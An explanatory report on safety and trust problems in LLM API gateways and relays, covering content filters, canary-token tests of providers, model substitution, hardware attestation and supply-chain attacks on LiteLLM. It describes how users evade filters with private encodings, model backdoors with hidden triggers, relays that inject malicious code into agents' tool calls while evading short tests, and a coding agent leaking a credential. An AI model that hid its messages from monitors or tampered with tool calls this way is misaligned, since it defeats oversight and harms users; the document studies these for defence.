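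The gateway's response to a flag therefore matters as much as the filter's accuracy. Blocking one harmless request in 1,000 may be tolerable in a chat, where the user can rephrase. But an agent that needs 500 harmless requests to finish a job would have about a 39 percent chance of having at least one blocked. The gateway's operator also could not justify suspending a customer or penalizing a provider over a single flag.

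A second, more thorough filter can remove most of the false flags. It can be slow and expensive because it reads only about 0.1 percent of the traffic. If it keeps 95 percent of the correct flags and 1 percent of the false ones, about 900 correct flags and 1,000 false ones remain. This assumes that the two filters' mistakes are unrelated. In practice, both may well flag the same harmless question from a chemistry teacher.

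The gateway can also count flags by customer. A harmless customer who sends 1,000 requests should receive about one false flag, while a customer who hides 20 harmful requests among 1,000 should receive about 20 flags. False flags aren't random, since a security company will attract many of them, but if they were, the harmless customer would have only about one chance in nine million of getting ten or more. Even with such exceptions, a reviewer can check a few hundred unusual accounts far more easily than 100,000 separate requests.

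### What the traffic leaves out

Many models reason through a problem before answering, and developers often hide the full reasoning. The gateway may receive only a summary, or an encrypted block that it must pass along but cannot read. OpenRouter's injection filter does not scan reasoning even when it is readable, and it also skips images, audio and files. OpenRouter could close some of these gaps by paying for more screening, but it still could not read encrypted reasoning.

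A gateway's tool-call check also can't stop calls to tools that run on the provider's own servers, because the model can search the web, read the results and run code before the gateway receives anything. If the application includes the search results in its next request, OpenRouter forwards some of those results unscanned, including those in Anthropic's format.

Customers can also hide text from a filter. OpenRouter's filter decodes two common encodings, Base64 and hexadecimal, but a customer can invent a private code and explain it to the model. Only a filter about as capable as the model could decode the conversation.

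Traffic also does not reveal how a developer trained a model. A model may have a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Millions of normal answers cannot rule this out if nobody has sent the trigger. It is easier to detect that a model's refusals have been removed, because an admission test would reveal it.

### Misuse spread over several providers

Suppose a criminal wants to steal bank passwords. They ask one provider's model to build a login page in a certain style, another's to write a polite email about account security, and a third's to write a program that stores form entries. Each request looks like everyday office work, so no provider sees enough to be suspicious, even with perfect records and an excellent classifier.

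The criminal may not need to plan this, because a gateway that picks providers by price and speed can automatically scatter one customer's requests among several companies. That makes it harder for any one provider to find patterns across related requests, as OpenAI hopes to do. Only the gateway then handles all of the requests.

Suppose a gateway has 10 million customers, and in a given week one in 100 makes each of the three requests for innocent reasons. A provider that saw only one of the requests would have about 100,000 customers to consider. If the requests were unrelated, only about ten innocent customers would make all three. The real number would be higher, because some companies build login pages, write security emails and store form entries in their normal business, but the combination would still narrow the search far more than any single request.

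A filter that judges each request separately can't detect the combination. Kodathala identifies a similar limit in aiAuthZ, where a series of tool calls can do harm even when the rules permit each one. To link requests, the gateway needs some record of past ones, though perhaps not their full text. A label such as "login page," a date and a code for the user could be enough to prompt a closer look, but even that record is hard to reconcile with zero data retention.

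The gateway also has to know that the three requests came from the same person. If a criminal splits them across three accounts, each account will show only one innocent-looking request. Conversely, when one account serves thousands of strangers, their unrelated requests can look like a plot when combined. Accurate user codes would separate these people's requests, provided that each person's code stays the same over time.

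## Can a gateway tell whether a provider keeps its promises?

Filters and tool-call checks work on text that passes through the gateway. A provider's promises are mostly about what happens afterwards on its own machines: whether it stores the prompt, who can read it and which model answers. OpenRouter requires every provider to publish a data policy, but this does not prove the provider follows it. In the second half of 2026, an outside security company tested these promises on a large scale and caught people reading prompts that should have stayed private.

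### The Dragos study

Moore is the chief research officer of Dragos, a cybersecurity company that mainly protects industrial systems. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) describes sending about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained its own canary tokens, which are unique fake secrets. Nobody could learn a token without reading its prompt, so any use of a token showed that someone had read the prompt.

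The tokens included web links, passwords and AWS keys. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) explains that the AWS keys were real but opened empty accounts, which recorded every attempt to use the keys. Dragos could match each attempt to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

Dragos found that attackers had broken into three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. During the largest breach, Dragos sent the host a couple of hundred AWS keys, one per request, over a few short periods in late October, and the attacker stole all of them.

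Some of those keys came from requests the host had rejected before any model ran. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), this suggests that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived. If so, the theft happened before a zero data retention (ZDR) setting could take effect. At the other two hosts, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag, which Moore said doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

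The thief tried some keys within hours, searched the accounts for files and passwords, and tried to add new users to keep access. Secrets from two of the hosts turned up together on one rented server, so the same attacker probably broke into both. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the hosts processed them alongside the bait.

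Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one AI marketplace, sellers attracted traffic by offering the lowest prices, turned on logging and read the prompts they received. They seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in manually. The same person tested several AWS keys, including one that Dragos had sent through a different router. That router's operator had been forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers, and has since told Dragos that it stopped.

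The most widespread leak involved a Chinese AI lab. Between July and October, its systems opened the secret links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models. For requests marked ZDR or "no data collection," the share was about two-thirds, so the privacy settings gave no visible protection. The same automated program also opened links from prompts that Dragos sent to US hosts reselling the lab's models.

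People also read at least one prompt. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent it, someone posted the link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt.

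Dragos did not name the lab at first. A week later, The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Dragos had named MiniMax as the lab whose cloud systems exposed users' confidential data. The report described the people who accessed the data as unidentified. Canary tokens show that someone read a prompt, but not always who read it or whether the provider allowed it.

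An opened link can also have an innocent explanation, since a model with web search may open it to answer the question. Timing helps to separate the two cases. OpenRouter told customers in an email about MiniMax that the delay was 40 to 130 hours, according to *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026). No model takes that long to answer, so someone must have stored the link for at least that long. One large US provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after Dragos had included it in a single request to the provider's search service.

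### How OpenRouter and the providers responded

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) appeared on November 22, three days after Dragos published its findings. OpenRouter had removed three providers, withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints and notified all customers who might be affected. The researchers had flagged some of the 125 endpoints, and OpenRouter added others as a precaution. OpenRouter also reported that the study had found no breach of OpenRouter's own systems.

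OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to test providers continuously. It is also checking whether providers secretly forward requests to other companies. An endpoint will need to pass some form of validation to regain ZDR status, but OpenRouter did not describe what that involves.

OpenRouter did not name the three providers it removed, or say whether they were the three that attackers had breached. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) tentatively identifies the removed providers as AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, citing a post on X. OpenRouter had been sending Phala between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, but sent none after November 11. The traffic stopped eight days before Dragos published, so OpenRouter probably acted on a private warning.

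A gateway can therefore punish a provider severely over its handling of data. But OpenRouter sent traffic to leaking providers for months before an outside company discovered the leaks. OpenRouter's continuous testing will matter more than removing providers if it catches the next leak sooner.

The providers' accounts describe quite different failures. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) concerns prompts that customers sent in June and July. According to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the company had saved samples of requests to three models in a private Hugging Face repository for software testing. An AI coding agent then accidentally published a credential for that repository in Together's public code. An intruder downloaded the samples, which included five of the researchers' decoy credentials. Together disclosed the leak on November 21,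 more than four months after it collected most of the samples.

Phala traced its breach to a monitoring dashboard and a server running in a developer mode that bypassed its main protection. Novita published a privacy notice about requests for MiniMax models. Atlas Cloud warned its customers to treat any sensitive information they had sent to MiniMax as exposed.

The intruder at Together found stored prompts, so storing less would have made the leak smaller or impossible. A logging baseline that made every provider keep 30 days of text would create more such targets. But deleting records would not have stopped the late-October thief, who seems to have copied requests as they arrived. The sample incident rule would have done little in the three break-ins, since a provider cannot report a breach it does not know about.

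### How many canaries a gateway needs

Suppose a host, or a thief inside it, copies one prompt in 100 and uses one in ten of the secrets in those copies. The chance that any one canary raises an alarm, *p*, is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. The chance that it raises no alarm is 1 − *p*. If the gateway sends *n* canaries and each has the same independent chance, the probability that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of at least one alarm is therefore:

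1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, this comes to 95 percent. The number of canaries needed rises in proportion as *p* falls:

| Chance that one canary raises an alarm | Canaries needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

These tests would add little to a large gateway's traffic. The MiniMax leak occurred with particular models on several hosts, so the gateway should test each endpoint separately. Sending 3,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens to each of 2,000 endpoints would use 6 billion tokens. Miller puts OpenRouter's traffic at roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, so a round of testing would use about one four-thousandth of a day's traffic.

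The gateway's canaries are also harder for a provider to recognize than an outside researcher's, because they can arrive through the same account as millions of real customers' requests. If the gateway passes user codes to providers, it will have to spread the canaries over many invented users.

Spreading canaries over time makes it easier to detect theft that comes in bursts. Suppose a thief copies everything a host receives during one hour each week and uses one in ten of the secrets. If the gateway spreads 3,000 canaries evenly over the week, about 18 will arrive during that hour, giving about an 85 percent chance of an alarm. Sending all 3,000 in one randomly chosen hour lowers the chance to about 0.6 percent, because there are 168 hours in a week.

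Canaries can't catch a reader who never uses the secrets. For that reader *p* is zero, so the formula gives zero however many canaries the gateway sends. A company could therefore train on the prompts or study its competitors' questions without being detected. Dragos caught people who opened links and tried passwords, so its results show only the minimum amount of reading that took place. Now that the study is public, careful thieves will probably avoid unfamiliar links and check keys more cautiously.

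A lack of alarms is therefore weak evidence that the host is behaving well. If 3,000 well-spread canaries raise no alarm, the gateway's operator can be fairly confident that *p* is below 0.001. But the host could still be storing every prompt, as long as fewer than one secret in 1,000 is used.

When an alarm sounds, the gateway has to find out which company leaked the prompt. Prompts that Dragos sent to US hosts reached the Chinese lab's scraper, so a gateway that blames the first host in the chain could punish the wrong company. Comparing models can help, because if a host leaks only the prompts it receives for one developer's models, the text is probably going to that developer.

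Dragos also traced routes by putting an image link in each request. Any system that fetched the image revealed its address and when it did so. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router tends to wrap its own error message around the one it receives from the next system, so the combined message exposes the chain. Of about 2,000 routes traced, several hundred included a system Dragos could not identify. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

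### Is the promised model running?

A host can keep every prompt private and still run a different model from the one it advertises. A smaller model or a compressed copy of the advertised one costs less to run. Either may refuse fewer harmful requests, so a gateway's test results for the advertised model may not apply to the one being served.

Ordinary benchmarks catch large differences. Moustafa published OpenRouter's scores for DeepSeek V4 Flash from September 7, 2026, when the scoreboard listed 32 companies serving the same weights, including DeepSeek itself. Twenty-eight of them scored between 84 and 90 percent on a set of difficult science questions. The table compares DeepSeek's endpoint with the four that fell well below that range:

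| Provider | Science questions | Tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| Nebius | 75.6% | 65.3% |
| DigitalOcean | 75.3% | 58.4% |
| Sail Research | 70.8% | 75.2% |
| OpenInference | 70.5% | 70.8% |

Chance does not explain gaps this large. On a 200-question test, an endpoint with a true score of 90 percent will score within about four points of that in 95 percent of attempts.

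However, a low score does not prove that the host swapped the model. DigitalOcean was among the worst hosts on the science questions when running DeepSeek, but among the best when running GLM 5.3 Flash, with a score of 89.6 percent. That looks more like a fault in one endpoint than a company policy of substituting cheaper models. Moustafa blames some failures on the software each host writes to turn a model's text into tool calls.

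The hosts' own descriptions are a poor guide to how well they run a model. Hosts can save money by storing each of a model's weights in fewer bits, and OpenRouter lets customers filter for hosts that declare a higher precision. But on this DeepSeek model, most hosts that declared 4-bit weights scored about as well as those that declared 8-bit weights, and OpenInference had the lowest science score despite declaring 8-bit weights.

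A gateway can also check particular features directly. Moustafa sent tiny images to hosts of MiniMax M3, a model that accepts images. Venice and Together reported that the request had succeeded, but returned replies stating that no image had been received. Some hosts of the DeepSeek model also seemed to ignore the setting that controls how long it reasons. A safety test has to cover such differences, since a host that drops images cannot be tested for harmful requests hidden in them.

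To detect smaller substitutions, a gateway needs to compare outputs statistically. A model chooses each token partly at random, so its answers to the same question can vary, and how often it gives each answer helps identify it. Suppose a gateway repeatedly asks both its own copy of an open-weight model and a host's endpoint to name an animal. The copy answers "cat" 40 percent of the time, and the endpoint does so 30 percent of the time. With about 360 answers from each, the gateway has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, using a test that has a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging a host whose frequencies are identical.

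A real test would use many questions and a stricter threshold, because a 5 percent error rate across 2,000 honest endpoints would produce about 100 false accusations. It would also have to tolerate small differences, since honest hosts use different chips and software.

Partial substitution is much harder to detect. If the host sends only one request in ten to the cheaper model, the gap between 40 and 30 percent shrinks to one percentage point, and the gateway needs about 100 times as many answers to detect it. A host that recognizes the test can avoid detection entirely by sending only the test questions to the right model.

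The comparison also needs a trustworthy reference. For an open-weight model, the gateway can download the weights and run them itself. For a proprietary model, it usually has to compare a cloud catalogue's endpoint with the developer's own, and the two will still match if the developer changes the model everywhere without announcing it. Comparing today's answers with last month's would show that the model had changed, but not whether it had improved.

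To check a safety baseline, the comparison must include some of the secret harmful requests from the admission test. A version of the model with its refusals removed might still match the original perfectly on harmless questions, such as being asked to name animals.

### Hardware attestation

All of these tests infer from the outside what is happening inside the provider. Hardware attestation offers more direct evidence. The host runs the model on a protected machine whose processor signs a certificate identifying the software that is running. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell hardware with this feature.

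Miller describes how a customer or gateway would use it:

1. The host publishes its source code, along with a fingerprint of the finished program. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The protected machine produces a signed certificate containing the fingerprint of the software it is actually running.
3. The customer or gateway checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.
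4. If they match, it encrypts the prompt so that only the software inside that machine can read it.

If the published code never saves prompts, a valid certificate is good evidence that the protected software doesn't save them. If the code also checks the fingerprint of the model's weights as it loads them, the certificate can show which model is running. An outside auditor can review old certificates if someone keeps them in a public log. Attestation could also support a logging rule by showing that the software stores records for 30 days and opens them only under certain conditions.

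Phala built its business on this technology but still suffered a breach. Miller concludes that the protection should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly, but the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. An outside developer had already reported similar problems in Phala's live service. A gateway can reduce this risk by checking a server's fresh certificate before sending it any text, and by refusing to use servers that fail.

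An attested program can still be insecure. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the company's models. The certificate had correctly identified the software, flaw included. On November 8, the intruder could have watched requests on one server, including those in confidential mode.

Outside reviewers came close to preventing the attack. Miller reports that teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed dozens of versions of NEAR AI's software. In August, teemoon noted that some of SGLang's control functions required no password. In September, it added that only NEAR AI's own proxy, a program that screens incoming requests, protected those functions from outside access. But teemoon missed both the flaw in the proxy and the control function that could run an attacker's code. Miller knows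 of only one professional audit of this kind of software, and of no private-inference provider that pays people for reporting flaws in it.

Physical access to the machine creates another weakness. In 2025, researchers intercepted signals between an older Intel processor and its memory, extracted the secret keys that sign certificates, and used them to forge certificates. Phala (2025) responded by moving to newer Intel and Nvidia technology. Because the host owns the machine, a dishonest host has far more opportunity to tamper with the hardware than an ordinary hacker does.

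A certificate also covers only the protected machine, not copies that a monitoring system, a reseller or the customer's own software made before the text reached it. In the strictest version, customers encrypt their prompts so that the gateway cannot read them either, which would disable its text filters. The gateway could instead read and filter each prompt, then encrypt it for the provider, but customers would have to trust the gateway with their text.

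Attestation is also rare among the hosts behind gateways. Miller estimates that providers that rely on it handle at most 0.5 percent of OpenRouter's traffic. OpenAI announced in November that it is testing private inference, so that share may grow. For now, a gateway could require attestation for its strictest privacy tier, but requiring it in the baseline would exclude nearly every provider.

### Which promises a gateway can check

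A gateway can check some promises just by sending well-designed test requests. For others, it needs certificates or records from the provider, and even with those, it has to take some promises on trust.

| Promise | Can the gateway test it? | Best available check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The endpoint refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones | From outside | A secret set of both kinds, repeated regularly | Providers that recognize the test, and new kinds of attack |
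| The advertised model is running | From outside | Benchmarks and statistical comparison with a trusted copy | Occasional substitution and very small changes |
| Nobody steals and uses secrets from prompts | From outside | Canary tokens spread over time and across endpoints | Anyone who reads the secrets without using them |
| The provider does not forward requests to undisclosed companies | From outside, in part | Route tracing and canaries | Systems that pass on text without leaving a trace |
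| The software handling a prompt does not save it | With the provider's help | Hardware attestation and a review of the code | Software flaws, physical tampering and copies made elsewhere |
| The provider keeps records for 30 days | With the provider's help | Asking it to produce the records of test requests sent 29 days earlier | Gaps in the records of other requests |
| The provider has deleted every copy | No | None | A copy that nobody uses or mentions |
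| Staff never read stored prompts out of curiosity | No | None, though access logs may expose careless staff | Anyone able to bypass or edit the logs |
| The provider reports every incident it discovers | No | None, though a canary may expose an unreported leak | Incidents known only to the provider |

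## Who checks the gateway itself?

A gateway can reliably check whether a provider keeps its promises only if the gateway is secure and its operator is honest. A dishonest operator could fake test results, copy the prompts it is supposed to protect, or change an answer and let the provider take the blame. Researchers have caught small gateways stealing secrets and altering commands, and in 2026 attackers twice put malware into a widely used gateway program.

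### Why a gateway can read and change everything

Applications and providers encrypt their connections so that eavesdroppers on the network can't read the traffic, but an ordinary gateway can. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the gateway decrypts the application's request, then encrypts it again for a separate connection to the provider. In between, it holds the prompt, including any passwords in it, as readable text. It handles the provider's answer and tool calls the same way.

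This access lets the gateway translate formats and run filters, but it also lets the operator change anything. The application cannot check whether it received the provider's exact answer or a substitute.

Changes made by a gateway are most dangerous when the application is an agent. If the gateway alters a command in a tool call but keeps the format valid, the agent's computer may run something the model never generated. Checking tool calls at the same gateway doesn't help, because a dishonest operator can skip the check. A separate check between the agent and its tools, like Kodathala's aiAuthZ, could still stop some altered commands.

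### Gateways that stole secrets or altered commands

For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 gateways. They bought access to 28 on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and found 400 free ones in public communities. According to Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, they ran a coding agent through each gateway in an isolated environment and carried out every tool call that came back. They also planted canary tokens, including AWS keys and a cryptocurrency wallet key.

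Nine gateways, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen used the AWS keys, and one emptied the wallet. In total, 17 or 18 gateways abused credentials, depending on whether the one that emptied the wallet also used an AWS key.

Two of the gateways that altered commands were set up to avoid detection, and a short test would probably have missed both. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other altered commands only in certain kinds of software project, and only when the agent was running commands without asking a person.

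About 2 percent of the gateways altered commands and 4 percent abused credentials. The true rates in this group may be higher, since some operators may have read credentials without using them. But the sample came from small resellers and free services, so it is weak evidence of how often a large marketplace would do the same.

An honest gateway operator can also send traffic to a dishonest gateway without knowing it. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoy gateways, which strangers found and used as suppliers. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that the decoys handled about 2 billion tokens of traffic, including 440 coding sessions that exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without human approval. The people running those agents probably didn't know the decoys existed, because normally only the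 first gateway in the chain is visible to an application.

### Relays that sell one model and behave like another

Relays can cheat their customers by serving a different model from the one advertised. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 relays through the published code of academic papers and tested 24 endpoints at three popular ones. They used fingerprinting, which compares an endpoint's answers with the typical answers of known models. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more differed substantially from the official model.

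Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 percent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google, but only about 37 percent through the relays. The relays' scores for harmful answers ranged from slightly below the official model's to nearly double. Gaps this large are another reason to test each endpoint separately, although a failed fingerprint does not prove that a relay swapped the model.

Fifteen of the 17 relays belonged to individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity, and four relays had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing. A safety baseline would be hard to enforce on such operators. The researchers excluded gateways that disclose their routing, such as OpenRouter.

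Commercial gateways have problems too. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents GateScope, an auditing tool the team built and used on ten of them. GateScope sends questions that distinguish one model from another, compares bills with published prices and measures delays. It also runs a 25-turn conversation in which the model is given an identity and a user's preference early on and is questioned about them later.

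The audit found undisclosed model substitutions, details lost from conversations, and charges that differed from the advertised prices. Losing details can matter for safety, because a gateway that cuts the beginning of a long conversation to save money may also cut the application's instructions about what the model must refuse.

The most recent of these audits, *What the Middleman Delivers* by Wu, Zhao and colleagues (November 2026), is more reassuring about malicious code. They tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, screened 3,332 responses to ordinary coding and setup questions, and confirmed no malicious insertions. This result does not contradict the study of 428 gateways, because Wu and colleagues did not run agents with real tools and planted credentials, which are what an attacker would want.

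They did find other problems:

- **Answers:** Seven of the ten relays that undercut official prices gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 7 percent of the time.
- **Tool permissions:** Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had turned tools off. None did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later.
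- **Billing:** Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, 60,000 extra tokens would add 30 cents to each request.

The researchers could not tell whether the extra tokens came from hidden text or false accounting. Hidden text would be worse for safety because it could change how the model responds. Dragos had already caught one seller adding hidden text.

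One test is not enough to judge a relay. Of the 35 relay-model combinations that the researchers tested twice, seven gained or lost a warning for unusual answers on the second test. Honest mistakes can also look like cheating. LiteLLM (2026) reported that a bug in its gateway in July stopped some customers from getting discounts for repeated text. Their daily spending doubled or tripled, although the answers were correct.

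### The LiteLLM compromises

Companies can avoid relays by running their own gateway, but then they have to trust its software. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its code. Attackers had compromised the scanner and used it to steal the credential for publishing new versions of LiteLLM.

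LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes malware that searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's. A gateway is an attractive target because it often holds a company's keys to every AI provider it uses. Help Net Security adds that the malware had access to every request and response on affected systems.

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes between the first upload and the block on downloads. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, because PyPI hosted the packages and gives a breakdown. The first user reported the problem after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI took about as long again to block downloads.

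In that time, people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. The number of affected companies is probably much smaller, since one company can download the program many times. Companies that had set their software to use an older version of LiteLLM were safe, as were those using its official container image, a ready-to-run package.

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process and began signing its container images so that customers could check where they came from. Attackers got through again on October 21. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explain how:

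1. In May, LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file but forgot to cancel the key.
2. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and steal a credential that gave full control of LiteLLM's code.
3. The attacker used this control to steal two engineers' credentials and redirect the release system to malicious code.
4. The attacker started the release with one stolen credential and approved it with another. Approval normally required a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster.

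The malicious version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for a little under two hours, and the infected container images stayed up almost an hour longer. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

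Checking signatures would not have helped much, because LiteLLM's own system "built, signed and published" the malware. A signature shows who released a program, but the program may still be harmful.

Safety features can also leak secrets. In March, LiteLLM reported that some customers' content filters could copy API keys into logs, where administrators and others with access could read them. Anyone enforcing a baseline that required more filtering and logging would need to check for the same mistake.

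### Sealing the gateway

Customers have few good ways to catch a dishonest gateway on their own. *Your Agent Is Mine* tested three defenses on the customer's side: blocking risky commands, looking for unusual ones and keeping a permanent log. Xie and colleagues report that attackers could evade all three. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) tested two defenses against 400 malicious tool calls on each of three programming tasks, and neither was reliable enough. One used a second model to review each call over a connection that bypassed the gateway, but the results depended heavily on which model was used.

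Xie and colleagues instead propose AEGIS, a gateway whose operator cannot read the traffic. A small program inside attested hardware receives the request, forwards it unchanged to a provider on a fixed list and returns the answer unchanged. A helper program on the customer's side checks the hardware's certificate before sending any text. The operator's ordinary server still handles accounts, billing and the choice of provider account, but has access only to metadata such as the length, timing and token count of each request.

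In tests, all four kinds of attack that worked on an ordinary gateway failed against AEGIS, which added about 6 milliseconds to each request. The protected program has only 851 lines of code, so it is fairly easy to audit. When the researchers planted ten flaws in it, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

AEGIS does not protect against a dishonest provider or compromised hardware, and it cannot translate requests between formats. It is designed for a gateway that one organization runs with its own provider accounts. A marketplace with 80 providers would have to publish a new version of the protected program whenever its list of destinations changed, and customers would have to approve each version.

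The biggest drawback for a safety baseline is that the operator can no longer filter content or check tool calls. OpenRouter, for example, could not screen for child sexual abuse material. The operator could still suspend customers and remove providers. It could also still send canaries and admission tests, because it writes that text itself.

The filter could also run inside the protected hardware. The operator would then learn only that the filter had blocked a request and the general reason. Customers could verify which filter was running, but auditors would have much more code to check. Publishing the filter would help attackers evade it, so the operator might have to show it to auditors privately and publish only its fingerprint.

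### Signed answers and route records

A less drastic remedy is for providers to sign their answers. Suppose a model tells a shop's chatbot to refund $20, and a dishonest gateway changes this to $900. The provider's signature would no longer match, so the chatbot could refuse to act. The signature also has to cover the request. Otherwise, the gateway could change the question and return the provider's signed answer to the altered question.

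Wu and colleagues, who review such proposals, note that the protection depends on what the provider signs and whose signatures the customer trusts. A host's signature can show that the host sent an answer, but not that it ran the right model. Providers would also have to agree to add signatures, and according to Liu and colleagues, none yet enforces this kind of check between the model and the customer.

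A gateway can block a signed answer entirely but cannot secretly edit it. Signing also complicates legitimate changes, such as translating formats or removing personal data from a prompt. Wu and colleagues describe proposals that would record changes to an answer, so a customer could tell a declared edit from tampering.

Having hosts sign their answers could help enforce a baseline. If a gateway accused a host of giving dangerous help, the signature would make it hard for the host to deny sending the answer. Requiring signatures would also protect the host from a gateway that invented evidence.

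The gateway could also record the endpoint it sent each request to, perhaps with the time and a fingerprint of the text. Wu and colleagues mention designs that produce routing records and run the gateway's software in an attested environment that the operator does not control. Such records could show that a removed provider had stopped receiving traffic, but not whether a listed provider had forwarded a request to someone else.

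Storage would be affordable. OpenRouter's 10 trillion daily tokens would amount to 5 billion requests if each request used 2,000 tokens. At 200 bytes per record, a day's records would take up about one terabyte, which fits on one ordinary disk. Privacy is a bigger concern, because even without the text, the records would show which customers used which models and when.

The remedies affect enforcement differently:

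| Remedy | Can the gateway still block harmful text? | Can it still edit text? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed gateway that only forwards text | No | No | No format translation, and customers must run a checking program |
| Sealed gateway with a filter inside | Yes | Yes, under rules that auditors can check | Much more code to audit |
| Signed answers | Yes | Only if it declares the change | Every provider must take part |
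| Route records | Yes | Yes | Stored information about customers' activity |

Signed answers and route records suit a safety baseline best because they make a gateway easier to check without disabling its filters. But they do not stop the gateway from reading or copying prompts, so customers with very sensitive text may still want a sealed gateway.

### Conflicts of interest

Even an honest operator may have financial reasons to enforce a baseline unevenly. Suppose a gateway keeps 5 percent of what its customers spend, and one host receives $10 million a year through it, which earns the gateway $500,000. If the gateway removes that host and 90 percent of the spending moves to its other hosts, the gateway loses $50,000 a year. But if the host is the only supplier of a popular model and half of the spending leaves the gateway, the gateway loses $250,000 a year.

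A gateway that earns money this way therefore has more reason to be strict with small, replaceable hosts than with major developers. It also loses more money by suspending a large customer than a small one, even if both have broken the same rule.

Stripe's ownership of OpenRouter creates another possible conflict of interest. If OpenRouter removed a provider whose payments Stripe handles, Stripe might also lose it as a payments customer. A provider might also worry that switching to a Stripe competitor would hurt its position on OpenRouter. There is no evidence here that Stripe has interfered with routing.

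OpenRouter promises to base routing only on what is best for the user, which partly addresses this concern. But outsiders cannot easily check the promise, since OpenRouter controls both the measurements and the lottery that uses them.

Route records would allow a better check. Suppose two hosts perform equally well and should each get half of the traffic for a model. In a sample of 10,000 requests, each host's share would usually fall between 49 and 51 percent. If a host that used Stripe received 55 percent, OpenRouter would have to explain why. An auditor would also need the performance data behind the lottery, because OpenRouter could otherwise justify almost any split.

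### When a shared gateway fails

Gateways usually make applications more reliable. Suppose each of three providers is unavailable 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, all three will be down together for only about 32 seconds a year. If the gateway is down 0.1 percent of the time, an application that uses it to switch between providers will lose about nine hours a year, instead of the 88 it would lose with one provider.

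But every application that uses the gateway would be down for those same nine hours. A hospital's note-taking software, a bank's support chat and thousands of other services could all stop, even if every provider was working.

Some of LiteLLM's failures show how this can start. In April 2026, if a customer's database stopped responding, LiteLLM could freeze for 30 to 120 seconds. The system supervising it then treated it as crashed and shut it down. In September, one large customer's gateways repeatedly ran out of memory because they kept ever-larger records of failed requests. These failures began when a provider was having trouble and a data store was unreachable, so the feature meant to keep applications running during a provider's outage helped cause another outage.

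Access rules can fail too. In February, a bug made LiteLLM reject requests to newly added Anthropic models from customers whose rules allowed all Anthropic models. The bug took about three hours to fix. These problems affected companies running their own copies of LiteLLM, but a similar mistake in a marketplace's safety baseline could block every customer at once. The operator could limit the damage by trying each new rule on 1 percent of traffic first.

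Applications can prepare for a gateway outage by keeping direct accounts with providers, but that traffic would bypass the baseline's filters and logs. A baseline could instead require important applications to have a backup gateway that follows the same rules. The backup should run different software, since the same bug can make two copies of a program fail.

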